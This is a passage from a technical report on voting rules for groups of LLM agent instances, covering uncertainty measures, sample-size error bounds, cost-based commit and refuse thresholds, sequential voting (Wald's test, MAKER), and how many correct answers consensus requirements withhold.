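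Instances that take similar steps can still reach different answers. On comparison questions, Llama's number of steps varied less than on questions that required it to link several facts, but its answers were less consistent (62 percent of runs gave the most common answer, compared with 77 percent). Conversely, in the disk example, one instance might back up the old files before deleting them while another deletes them immediately. Their final function calls would be identical, but only the first would leave a way to recover a file. Comparing only the last steps would miss this difference, and it would also miss incompatible reasons for choosing the same deletion.

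*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring uncertainty over the whole run. If entropy is the measure, the total is the uncertainty in the initial task plus, for every step, the uncertainty in the agent's action and in the response from the user or tool. The response matters because two instances may propose different remedies simply because their disk checks returned different results. Estimating the total by sampling would require many complete runs, which Oh and colleagues consider impractical for long tasks. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) adds that a confidence score at the final step comes too late to prevent an early mistake.

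Recursive semantic divergence, the measure that Abichandani and colleagues propose, is meant to estimate future disagreement while a run is still in progress. It starts from a distance between two actions, which GPT-4.1 judges to be 0 if each action entails the other, 1 if either contradicts the other, and 0.5 if the case is unclear. In a check, GPT-4.1 labeled as contradictions all 695 pairs of calls to different tools and 93.9 percent of 343 pairs of calls to the same tool with different arguments. In the disk example, nine of the ten pairs would therefore probably have a distance of 1, for an average of 0.9. At this stage, the measure is close to one minus the share of agreeing pairs, and a 90-day deletion is as far from a 30-day deletion as an enlarged volume is.

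The measure then adds up the distances between two independent runs from the same starting point:

U = E[d(a₀, a₀′) + γ d(a₁, a₁′) + γ² d(a₂, a₂′) + …]

Here a_t and a_t′ are the actions of the two runs at step t, d is the distance between them, E is the average over possible pairs of runs, and γ is a discount below 1 that gives later steps less weight. In the experiments γ was 0.8, so disagreement three steps ahead counted about half as much as immediate disagreement, and U could not exceed 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.

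The formula pairs actions by position, even after the runs have diverged. Abichandani and colleagues give the example of one run that books a hotel and then a flight, and another that books the flight first. GPT-4.1 would label the first two pairs of actions contradictions, adding 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 to the total, although both runs end with the same bookings. Later actions may also differ for good reason, because earlier ones have put the runs in different situations.

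Abichandani and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict U from the text of a run so far. They used data from repeated runs on 13 airline customer-service tasks from τ²-bench and 29 general tasks from ToolSandbox, two sets of tests for agents. The trained network can score a situation without extra runs or further calls to GPT-4.1, but it may need retraining for a new kind of work.

The exact value of U limits how much two runs can disagree. The probability that their total disagreement reaches some level δ is at most U/δ, and the probability that their next actions contradict each other is at most U. Two actions from different groups of equivalent actions are at least 0.5 apart, so the probability that the runs draw from different groups is at most 2U. If U is below 0.25, the most probable group therefore has a probability of at least 1 − 2U. For example, when U is 0.1, the next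 actions contradict each other at most 10 percent of the time, and one group has a probability of at least 80 percent.

These limits apply to the true value of U, but the network only estimates it. Abichandani and colleagues show that the largest possible error at each step, from the judge and from compressing the text, can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), or 5 in their setup. This guarantee is weak in practice because GPT-4.1 labeled 2.3 percent of identical tool calls as contradictions, which makes its worst-case error 1. The bound on the total error is therefore at least 5, the full range of U.

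The experiments used the score as a reward in further training to make models behave more consistently. Abichandani and colleagues tested four small Qwen models on both sets of tasks and measured how much progress varied between attempts, relative to its average. Variation fell in seven of the eight combinations of model and task set, by up to 50.5 percent, and the average amount of each task completed rose in all eight. In the remaining combination, variation increased by 14.2 percent. On one of its tasks, the model failed more consistently after training, and its average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125.

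A direct measurement of disagreement gave mixed results. After training, the average score for a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters fell from 0.672 to 0.317 on the ToolSandbox tasks but barely changed on the airline tasks, from 0.873 to 0.875. Even the lowest of these averages is above the 0.25 threshold for guaranteeing a dominant action. The tests of the Qwen 2.5 models covered only eight tasks in each set, with eight attempts per task, so a single task could noticeably change the results.

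### How far off can a small sample be?

Five proposals give only a rough picture of what a model tends to propose. Mehta estimates the error with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent observations is likely to be from its expected value. Let s* be the probability of the model's most likely answer. According to Mehta, the agreement score of k runs is within

ε_k = √(ln(2/δ) / (2k))

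of s* with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95 percent confidence, this margin is 0.78 with 3 runs, 0.43 with 10 and 0.30 with 20. Mehta calls the bound vacuous for 3 runs and says that it becomes informative at 20 or more. For the five instances in the disk example, the margin would be 0.61, which is larger than the agreement score itself.

The one-line proof of this result has a gap. It applies Hoeffding's inequality to the share of runs that give the model's most likely answer, an answer that does not depend on the sample. But the agreement score uses the most common answer in the sample. That answer has at least as many votes as the model's most likely one, so the proof limits how far the score can fall below s* but not how far it can rise above s*. An inflated score is the kind of error that leads to false commits.

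The formula can fail in extreme cases. Suppose a model has 1,000 equally likely answers and runs once. One run always agrees with itself, so the score is 1, while s* is 0.001. For 70 percent confidence, the formula gives a margin of 0.97, so the score should be within 0.97 of s* at least 70 percent of the time, but the difference is always 0.999. At 95 percent confidence, the margins are so wide that this flaw may have little effect. For 3 runs, a direct calculation confirms the stated margin of 0.78.

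The upward bias matters for small groups. If a model is equally likely to choose either of two actions, five instances have an average agreement score of 0.69, even though s* is 0.5. With five equally likely actions, s* is 0.2, the average score is 0.46, and 96 percent of groups would score at least 0.4, the score in the disk example. Two votes out of five are therefore very weak evidence that the model prefers the 30-day deletion to the alternatives.

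If the list of possible actions is known, we can repair the proof by applying Hoeffding's inequality to each action and adding the probabilities of error. With five possible actions, the score then has at most a 5 percent chance of exceeding s* by more than 0.48 for 10 runs, or by more than 0.34 for 20. Alternatively, one instance can choose an action, and we can count how many new instances propose the same one. The action is then fixed before the vote, as Hoeffding's inequality requires.

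Entropy is also biased in small samples, but downward, because a sample may miss some of the model's less likely answers. Under a simple model of how common different answers are, McCabe and colleagues calculate that ten samples should be expected to miss at least one group of answers if there are more than four. They adapt a method from ecology that estimates how many species a survey has missed. If n samples contain m groups, f of which appear only once, the estimated total number of groups is

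m·n / (n − f)

The disk example has four distinct actions, three of which appear once, so the estimate is 4 × 5 / (5 − 3) = 10 possible actions. Grouping all deletions together lowers the estimate to 5. Five proposals are too few for either estimate to be precise, but both suggest that more instances would produce new ideas.

McCabe and colleagues combine this estimate with another based on similarities between answers, and use the result to correct the entropy. They tested the method on five models with ten samples per question, using the entropy of 100 samples as the reference. On a set of biomedical questions, the average squared error fell from 1.64–2.04, depending on the model, to 0.69–0.83. The reference is itself an estimate, so the true errors may differ somewhat from these figures.

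Both biases make the instances look more united than they are. The share of agreeing pairs has neither bias if the instances are independent. Averaged over many groups of five, this share equals the true probability that two instances agree, but it can be far off for any one group.

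## How many instances should have to agree before the action is committed?

In the disk example, the most common proposal is to delete files older than 30 days, with two votes out of five. The system's voting rule determines whether it should act on two votes.

Under plurality, the action with the most votes wins, however few it has, so the deletion would go ahead. A majority rule requires more than half of the votes, a supermajority rule requires some larger share, and a unanimity rule requires all of them. Under a single-veto rule, one objection blocks the action, which is the same as unanimity if every instance has to vote yes or no. If an instance can crash or not answer, its silence blocks the action under unanimity but not under a single veto.

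*Voting or Consensus?* (2025), a comparison of decision rules for groups of language-model agents, requires more than 50 percent of votes for a majority and more than 66 percent for a supermajority. With five instances, a majority takes three votes and a supermajority takes four. With three instances, both take two votes, because two out of three is 66.7 percent. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes a majority as 50 percent of the agents. Taken literally, this would let two conflicting actions each win a majority in a group of four.

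Instances can also express more than one preference. In approval voting, each instance votes for every action it would accept. In cumulative voting, as *Voting or Consensus?* describes it, each divides up to 25 points among the options. In the disk example, approval voting could give the 90-day deletion three votes instead of one.

The result also depends on who chooses the action to vote on. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), a study of systems meant to withstand faulty or malicious agents, tested schemes in which a leader makes a proposal for the other agents to vote on. Accuracy was 50 when a proposal needed a majority to pass and 64 when it needed two-thirds. Both schemes would accept a poor proposal if enough agents voted for it. A third scheme, in which several agents scored every worker's answer, reached 71.

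### Five votes on one action

Suppose an operator asks five instances to approve or reject a refund. Each approves a valid refund with probability 0.9 and an invalid one with probability 0.1. The calculations in this section assume that the instances' errors are independent, which the report later checks against evidence.

If each instance approves with probability q, the probability of at least t approvals is

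P(at least t) = Σ_{i=t}^{5} C(5, i) · q^i · (1 − q)^(5−i)

where C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose i instances out of five. With q = 0.1, the formula gives the share of wrong refunds that the system pays. With q = 0.9, it gives the share of right refunds that it pays, and the rest are false refusals.

| Approvals required | Wrong refunds paid (false commits) | Right refunds withheld (false refusals) |
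|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.046% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The first row shows the unilateralist's curse, and the last row shows the same problem with vetoes. The second column has the same values as the first in reverse order because the instances are equally good at recognizing right and wrong refunds. A majority of three makes each error less than a tenth as often as a single instance would.

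Adding instances can reduce both errors at once. With nine instances and a threshold of six, the system pays 0.006 percent of wrong refunds and withholds 0.83 percent of right ones, both lower than with four out of five. But the threshold must rise more slowly than the number of instances, because requiring all nine to approve would withhold 61 percent of right refunds.

### Setting the threshold from costs

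The operator needs to know how often wrong refunds come up and how much each error costs to choose a row of the table. If nine requests in ten are right, the odds that a request is right are 9 to 1 before any vote.

The votes change these odds by a factor called the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting those votes if the refund is right divided by the probability of getting them if it is wrong. An approval is nine times as likely for a right refund as for a wrong one (0.9 against 0.1), so it multiplies the odds by 9. A rejection divides them by 9. After v approvals and 5 − v rejections, the likelihood ratio is

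9^v / 9^(5−v) = 9^(2v−5)

Multiplying by the initial odds of 9 gives 9^(2v−4). The odds that the refund is right are therefore even after two approvals, 81 to 1 after three, 6,561 to 1 after four and 531,441 to 1 after five.

Committing risks the cost of a false commit, weighted by the probability that the refund is wrong. Refusing risks the cost of a false refusal, weighted by the probability that it is right. Committing has the lower expected cost when

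prior odds × likelihood ratio > cost of a false commit / cost of a false refusal

If a false commit is 10 times as harmful as a false refusal, three approvals out of five are enough. If it is 1,000 times as harmful, the system needs four, and at 10,000 times it needs all five. Above 531,441 times, the system should refuse even if all five instances approve, because five votes cannot provide enough evidence.

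The error rates lead to the same thresholds. Among 10,000 requests, 9,000 are right and 1,000 are wrong. If a false refusal does one unit of harm and a false commit does 1,000, a threshold of three results in about 8,600 units of harm, mostly from about nine false commits. The total falls to about 1,200 at a threshold of four, then rises to about 3,700 at a threshold of five because the system refuses so many honest customers.

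The right threshold also depends on the requests and the model. If only one request in ten were right, each cost ratio would require one more vote, except 10,000, where even unanimous approval would not justify a commit. Some models may also approve too readily. If each instance still approved 90 percent of right refunds but also approved 30 percent of wrong ones, an approval would only triple the odds that a refund is right, while a rejection would divide them by seven. Starting again from odds of 9 to 1, cost ratios of 10 and 1,000 would require four and five votes, and even unanimous approval would not justify a commit at 10,000.

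To find these approval rates, an operator can run the model on past cases with known outcomes. *Efficient LLM Collaboration via Planning* (2025) reports one such check of accepted answers, for a system that accepts a small model's answer when enough samples agree and otherwise goes on to further stages that can involve a larger, paid model. Of 219 answers accepted at the first stage, 8.7 (3.97 percent) were wrong; the fractional count suggests an average over several runs. Higher thresholds improved accuracy but led to more paid calls. A refusal in that system only leads to another attempt, which favors a fairly strict threshold.

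### Chow's reject option

The cost rule above assumes that refusing a wrong refund is free. That assumption fails if every refusal goes to a human reviewer, who takes the same time whether the refund is right or wrong. Chow (1957) analyzed a similar choice for machines that recognize written characters and can reject a character instead of guessing. Chow assigned weights to the different errors, to rejection and to correct recognition to find the system with the lowest expected loss.

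*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the simplest version of the resulting rule. A correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c. The rule is to reject when

max_z η_z(x) ≤ 1 − c

where η_z(x) is the probability that case x belongs to class z. If the most probable class has probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p and rejecting costs c, so answering is cheaper only when p is above 1 − c.

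With two classes, the uncertain cases fall in the middle of the probability range. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example c = 0.2, where the system answers yes above a probability of 0.8, no below 0.2, and rejects everything in between. For refunds, the system would pay the first group, decline the second and escalate the third.

The same reasoning works when the two errors have different costs. Suppose paying a wrong refund costs $1,000, declining a right one costs $10, and a review costs $2 and is always right. After three approvals, the refund has a 1 in 82 chance of being wrong. Paying it would cost $12.20 on average and declining it $9.88, both more than a review, so the system should escalate. It should also escalate after two approvals, pay after four or five, and decline after one or none. Without the reviewer, declining would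 be the cheaper choice after three approvals, even though the refund is almost certainly right.

Chow's rule requires probabilities that nobody knows exactly. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) makes this objection, adds that operators usually don't know the costs either, and proposes limits on rejection rates instead. For example, an operator who will accept at most 10 percent false refusals can choose a threshold of four from the table above without estimating the cost of fraud. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that the exact probability often doesn't matter. If the cutoff is 0.8, an estimate of 0.88 leads to the same decision as one of 0.96. But when the estimate approaches certainty quickly as votes are added, as it does here, wrong approval rates can put a case on the wrong side of the cutoff.

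Chow showed in 1970 that stricter rejection brings diminishing returns, and *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains and uses this result. The slope of the curve relating errors to rejections equals the rejection threshold. If the system rejects any case with an error probability above 0.2, about one in five of the borderline cases would have been an error, compared with only one in a hundred at a threshold of 0.01.

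Votes among five instances follow the same pattern. Over the 10,000 requests, raising the threshold from two to three stops 73 wrong refunds and 73 right ones. Raising it from three to four stops 8 more wrong refunds and 656 more right ones. Raising it from four to five stops fewer than one wrong refund, on average, and another 2,952 right ones.

### Voting until the evidence is strong enough

A fixed group of five often collects more votes than it needs. If the first three instances approve and the threshold is three, the other two cannot change the result. But in a close case, five votes may be too few. Sequential voting adds instances one at a time and checks after each vote whether to stop.

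The method comes from Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*. The investigator chooses how much risk of each wrong decision to accept, then collects cases until the evidence favors one course strongly enough. In Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the evidence is the likelihood ratio, recalculated after every observation. If α is the acceptable rate of false commits and β the acceptable rate of false refusals, the system should

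- commit when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α
- refuse when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α)
- take another vote otherwise.

For the five refund instances, the ratio after any number of votes is 9 to the power of approvals minus rejections. Only the difference matters, so three approvals and two rejections count for as much as one approval alone. If the operator accepts false commits in 0.02 percent of wrong refunds and false refusals in 2 percent of right ones, the upper boundary is 4,900 and the lower boundary is about 0.02. The ratio passes the upper boundary when approvals lead by four (9⁴ = 6,561) and the lower boundary when they trail by two (1/81, or about 0.012). The actual error rates are lower, at about 0.015 and 1.2 percent, because each vote changes the ratio by a factor of nine, which makes it overshoot the boundaries.

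Wald and Wolfowitz proved that among all tests of the same power, the sequential probability ratio test needs the fewest observations on average. The theorem covers a choice between two exactly specified hypotheses, such as approval rates of 0.9 and 0.1, so its guarantee may not hold if the operator has estimated those rates badly.

Language-model researchers have mostly used early stopping to save money on questions with a single answer. They usually start from self-consistency, which samples many answers to the same question and returns the most common one. Earlier work typically drew 40 or 64 samples, according to *ConSol* (2025), which applies Wald's test to this task. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023) introduced Adaptive-Consistency, which checks after each sample whether the leading answer is likely to stay in front. It needed 3.3 times fewer samples on average, and up to 7.9 times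 fewer.

*Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes a simple form of the check. Let v₁ and v₂ be the vote counts of the two leading answers. If every possible split between them was equally likely beforehand, the leader's true share has a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution. Sampling stops when the probability that this share exceeds one half is high enough. That probability is 94 percent after three votes to none, 97 percent after four to none, and 89 percent after four to one. A system that requires 95 percent would stop after four unanimous votes but continue if one of the first five disagreed.

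This probability describes what the model tends to answer. To estimate whether the action is right, as in the refund calculation, the operator also needs to know how often the model approves right actions and how often it approves wrong ones. Adaptive-Consistency also has no way to refuse, because it returns the current majority answer whenever it stops.

Close splits take many samples to settle. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) cites theoretical work in which the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the gap between the leading answers, so halving the gap requires about four times as many. If a model gives one answer 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent, Wald's test takes an average of about 59 samples to pick the more common one with 99 percent reliability. For a split of 55 to 45, it takes about 225. The same paper describes newer methods that remain valid however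 often the system checks the count as samples arrive. These include MMC, which certifies that an answer has an absolute majority, and CITE, which certifies only that it has a plurality.

### First to lead by k

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies sequential voting at a much larger scale. Its system, MAKER, divides a long task into single steps and asks several instances of one model to propose each step. It takes an action as soon as that action has k more votes than any other. This rule, called first-to-ahead-by-k voting, is based on Wald's test.

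Suppose that each instance proposes the correct action with probability p and otherwise always makes the same mistake. This is the worst case, since mistakes that differ split the opposing vote. The count then behaves like a gambler's winnings in a game that ends at a gain or loss of k, and the correct action wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If each instance has a 0.9 chance of choosing the correct action (p = 0.9), committing at a lead of one vote is right 90 percent of the time, a lead of two 98.8 percent and a lead of three 99.86 percent. Requiring a larger lead, k, improves accuracy only if p is above one half. At p = 0.4, the correct action wins 23 percent of the time with k = 3 and under 2 percent with k = 10, because a larger required lead makes the more common choice, which is now the wrong one, more likely to win.

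In a task of s steps, every vote has to come out right, so the probability of finishing without an error is P^s. To finish with a probability of at least t, the system needs a lead of

k_min = ⌈ ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p) ⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The table applies the formula to a 95 percent chance of finishing.

| Steps | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
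| 1,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 11 | 6 | 4 |

The required lead k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so a task a thousand times longer needs a lead only one to three votes larger. The total number of model calls is about s·k/(2p − 1), which rises only slightly faster than the length of the task.

These savings depend on voting at every step. If each instance had to produce m steps before a vote, two instances would rarely produce exactly the same sequence. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that this would multiply the cost per step of getting a usable vote by 1/p^(m−1). At p = 0.99, the factor is 2.7 for 100 steps and about 23,000 for 1,000.

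Researchers tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Cognizant, whose laboratory built MAKER, reports in *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) that reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, working alone, failed completely beyond about eight disks.

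Meyerson and colleagues gave each instance the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and asked it to return the next move and the resulting position. They first estimated each model's error rate on a random sample of steps, then used the formulas to project the cost of the full run. GPT-4.1-mini had by far the lowest projected cost of the proprietary models, although GPT-4.1-nano cost less per token and o3-mini made fewer errors. For GPT-4.1-mini, the formula gave k = 3.

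At least three instances worked on each step, so the run took more than three million model calls. Before the vote, MAKER discarded any response that was too long or in the wrong format, since both were signs of confusion. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for shorter ones. MAKER finished the puzzle without an error, and almost every step was settled in the first few votes. Using GPT-4.1-mini instead of the other proprietary models was projected to save thousands of dollars.

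A single successful run is consistent with the predicted 95 percent chance of success but cannot confirm it. The task also suits the method unusually well, because every step has one correct move, the instances already have the strategy, and the steps are nearly uniform. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle, and that they tested whether the instances could carry out a plan but not whether they could make one.

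One step took 18 votes. The correct move put disk 2 on a peg that held only disk 13, but some instances proposed an illegal move, putting disk 13 on top of disk 2. These instances disagreed with each other about the resulting position, and the system required an exact match, so it split their votes between two candidates. The vote would have been closer if the system had grouped votes by move alone.

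### Adding a way to refuse

First-to-ahead-by-k voting continues until one action leads by k votes. If a model is equally likely to propose either of two actions, a lead of three takes nine votes on average, and the system then carries out whichever action happened to get ahead. The final count looks like a decision even though the model has no preference. The system has to move something in the Towers of Hanoi, but an operator deciding on a refund can also do nothing.

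The simplest remedy is to cap the number of votes. If the system refuses when no action has gained a three-vote lead by the seventh vote, it refuses 42 percent of the time when the model is evenly split, but only 2 percent of the time when each instance has a 90 percent chance of proposing the same action. A lower cap would make the system refuse more often in both cases.

The other remedy is a second boundary, as in Wald's original test. When the instances vote on a single action, the system commits if approvals get far enough ahead and refuses if rejections do. When they propose different actions, "do nothing" can be one of the candidates, and the system refuses if it wins. If wrongly committing does more harm than wrongly refusing, the system can require a larger lead to commit than to refuse.

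The next table compares several rules for the refund example. To calculate the average number of votes, we assume that nine requests in ten are right and that the system stops collecting votes as soon as the result is certain.

| Rule | False commits | False refusals | Average votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three approvals out of five | 0.86% | 0.86% | 3.3 |
| Four out of five | 0.046% | 8.1% | 4.1 |
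| Five out of five | 0.001% | 41% | 3.8 |
| Lead of three to commit or to refuse | 0.14% | 0.14% | 3.7 |
| Lead of four to commit, two behind to refuse, at most ten votes | 0.015% | 1.9% | 4.6 |

The last rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than four out of five, but needs about half a vote more on average. If a false commit is 10,000 times as bad as a false refusal, unanimity is the best of the fixed rules, with a total loss of about 3,800 units over 10,000 requests. The last rule reduces the loss to about 1,700 because it refuses far fewer correct refunds, though it allows slightly more false commits. Waiting for votes one at a time slows the decision, although the system can start the first few instances together, as MAKER did.

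*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) applies Wald's test to agents that discuss a question. If they reach no consensus, the system can report this and show a human the individual high-confidence votes. The paper relies on simulation, and it warns that the test can stop early on a wrong answer if the agents quickly agree on one that sounds confident.

Other systems also set a cap, but they choose an answer when they reach it instead of refusing. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* describes a framework in which the first agent's solution becomes the answer if the agents reach no decision within the permitted number of rounds. In a smaller test on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues chose the candidate with the most votes if none reached the required count. For refunds, the first rule would let one instance issue the payment because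 the group had failed to agree on it.

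## How many right actions does a consensus requirement refuse?

In the refund example, requiring all five instances to approve withholds 41 percent of right refunds if their errors are independent. Experiments with real models have produced different figures.

A system that answers some cases and refuses others is doing selective prediction. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's reject option and to Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener, who in 2010 described it as a trade-off between two quantities. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If the system commits whenever the agreement score s reaches a threshold τ, then over n cases

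coverage(τ) = (1/n) Σ_i g_i

risk(τ) = Σ_i g_i ℓ_i / Σ_i g_i

where g_i is 1 if case i has s ≥ τ and 0 otherwise, and ℓ_i is 1 if the leading answer to case i is wrong and 0 if it is right.

Plotting risk against coverage as τ rises gives a risk-coverage curve. At full coverage, the risk is the overall error rate. The curve would stay flat at that level if agreement were unrelated to correctness, however much the system refused. If agreement separated right from wrong perfectly, the risk would fall to zero once the system had refused every wrong case. A smaller area under the curve means a better ranking. Because stricter rules usually look more accurate, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods at the same coverage.

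Neither quantity directly gives the number of right actions refused. To find it, we also need A, the share of all cases in which the leading answer is right. If the system has coverage c and a share a of its commits are right, the share of refused cases in which the leading answer was right is

(A − c·a) / (1 − c)

Suppose the leading answer is right 80 percent of the time, and the system answers only half the cases, with 90 percent accuracy. Its error rate falls from 20 to 10 percent, but 70 percent of its refusals are false refusals, where the leading answer was right. As Sethi (2026) notes in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, withholding answers can never increase the number of right ones.

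### Ten runs on each of 200 questions

Mehta's main experiment used 200 HotpotQA questions and the search agents described earlier. Each of four models attempted every question ten times at temperature 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs. An answer counted as right if it contained the reference answer or the reference answer contained it.

Mehta called a question consistent for a model if the model's ten runs on it followed one or two different action sequences, and inconsistent if they followed four or more. The number of questions in each group is in brackets.

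| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Consistent questions | Inconsistent questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 86.4% (155) | 60.3% (32) |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 85.9% (141) | 53.1% (29) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 82.3% (61) | 64.7% (104) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 86.5% (122) | 41.2% (66) |

Every model was 18 to 45 percentage points more accurate on its consistent questions, but three of the four were still right more than half the time on the inconsistent ones. A rule that refused all of Llama's inconsistent questions would refuse 104 out of 200, and Llama's runs were right about 65 percent of the time on those.

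Hard questions might make a model both inconsistent and wrong. To check this, Mehta rated each question's difficulty by the average accuracy of all four models. On the 132 easy questions, the gap shrank to 17 points for Gemini, 11 for Llama and 7 for GPT-5, and disappeared for Claude. On the 32 medium questions, it ranged from 6 to 34 points, though some of these groups had as few as six questions. On the 36 hard questions, three of the models were slightly less accurate when they were consistent. Strict scoring explains this reversal, because it marked down answers such as "Kelly Osbourne" where the reference was "Kelly Lee Osbourne." When Mehta scored answers by the words they shared with the reference, consistent answers to hard questions scored 9 to 16 points higher than inconsistent ones.

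Mehta also calculated the correlation between accuracy and the number of action sequences with difficulty held constant. It was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and almost zero for Claude. Difficulty therefore explains much of the original gap, although the difficulty rating includes each model's own results, so this check may also remove part of a real effect. A score that only reflects difficulty is still useful to an operator who just wants to know which cases to refuse, but it would be much less useful for requests that are all about equally hard.

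A simpler way to find risky cases is to ask the model how confident it is. Mehta did this after each of five runs on each of 100 questions, and compared the stated confidence with agreement between runs using AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks less reliable than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | Agreement between runs | Stated confidence |
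|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.739 | 0.481 |
| GPT-5 | 0.734 | 0.547 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.651 | 0.522 |

Combining the two signals did not improve on agreement alone. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a less clear advantage for agreement when testing GPT-4.1-mini on 50 questions from GPQA, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions. Agreement correlated slightly better with correctness (0.31 against 0.21), but stated confidence had the better risk-coverage curve. Only 39 of the 50 confidence ratings were readable, so the second result may partly reflect which questions were excluded.

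Even a useful signal can produce many false alarms. Across all 200 questions, the best warning rule for Claude flagged 64 percent of the questions Claude got wrong, but only 24 percent of the questions it flagged had wrong answers. A system that refused every flagged question would therefore make about three false refusals for each error it stopped. For Gemini, 72 percent of the flagged questions had wrong answers.

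### Three runs, used in two ways

An operator who runs the model three times can take the most common answer, or can answer only if all three runs agree. Mehta simulated both rules by repeatedly drawing three of the ten runs for each question.

| Model | One run | Majority of three | All three agree | Coverage when all three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
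| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

The majority vote added at most two points to accuracy, because nearly every run made the same mistake on some questions. Using ten runs raised Llama's accuracy by 4.4 points but slightly lowered Gemini's. Requiring all three runs to agree raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three models, but by only 1.2 points for Gemini.

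Voting can help more in other settings. Sethi tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 60 tasks in a simulated house, where the agent moves around and handles objects. Voting on each action, with two to four samples, raised success from 86.7 to 93.3 percent, a gain of four tasks. With a much smaller model, the agent completed the same 11 of 30 tasks with and without voting. But the small model's agreement score distinguished successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.91, so an operator could have used it to refuse doubtful tasks.

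Mehta does not report how many right answers the stricter rule refused, so we calculated the number from the published figures using the formula above. The next table shows the results per 100 questions, counting an answer as right if the majority vote would have been right.

| Model | Right, committed | Wrong, committed | Right, refused | Wrong, refused | Share of refusals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
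| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.9 | 6.9 | 28.7 | 17.5 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.3 | 7.5 | 27.9 | 10.3 | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 48.6 | 6.6 | 31.5 | 13.3 | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.5 | 17.2 | 24.8 | 10.5 | 70% |

The majority answer was right in 62 to 73 percent of the cases that the unanimity rule refused. The rule withheld 34 to 39 percent of the right answers that a majority vote would have given. For GPT-5, it withheld 13 wrong answers and about 31 right ones per 100 questions.

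For Llama, requiring unanimity withheld 1.6 right answers for each wrong one it stopped. The ratio was 2.4 for GPT-5 and Gemini and 2.7 for Claude. If refusals do no harm beyond withholding right answers, unanimity beats a majority vote whenever a false commit does more harm than that many false refusals. A payment to a fraudster would often be that harmful, but a wrong film recommendation probably would not.

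Gemini's ratio of right to wrong answers withheld looks as good as GPT-5's only because Gemini makes more mistakes. If Gemini refused questions at random, it would withhold 2.6 right answers for each wrong one, barely worse than the 2.4 it withholds when unanimity is required. GPT-5 would withhold 4.0 if it refused at random.

Stricter rules had diminishing returns. When all five runs had to agree, GPT-5 reached 90.2 percent accuracy at 48.1 percent coverage. Compared with requiring three out of three, this stopped about two more wrong answers per 100 questions but withheld about five more right ones. Requiring four out of five gave 86.9 percent accuracy at 62.3 percent coverage, which was slightly less accurate than three out of three but gave seven more answers per 100 questions.

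### Disagreements that were only about wording

Some of these refusals were probably unnecessary, because some answers counted as different were equivalent. At least two of three runs gave the same answer on 79 to 85 percent of questions. On the rest, all three answers differed, and the majority vote picked one of them. If the three answers had really been different, at most one could have been right, so an arbitrary pick would be right at most a third of the time. By the same calculation as before, the pick was right 44 percent of the time for Llama, 69 percent for GPT-5, 70 percent for Claude and 76 percent for Gemini.

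The most likely explanation is that the vote count treated different wordings as different answers, while the lenient scoring accepted more than one of them. For the last three models, over half of the three-way splits must have included at least two acceptable answers. Mehta's accuracy figures also show how much wording varied. Under the lenient scoring, 81.5 percent of Claude's answers were right, but only 43.6 percent matched the reference exactly. Grouping answers by meaning before counting them would probably have raised coverage, perhaps with little loss of accuracy. It could also have revealed more unanimous wrong answers, so the net effect is uncertain.

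### Easier and harder questions

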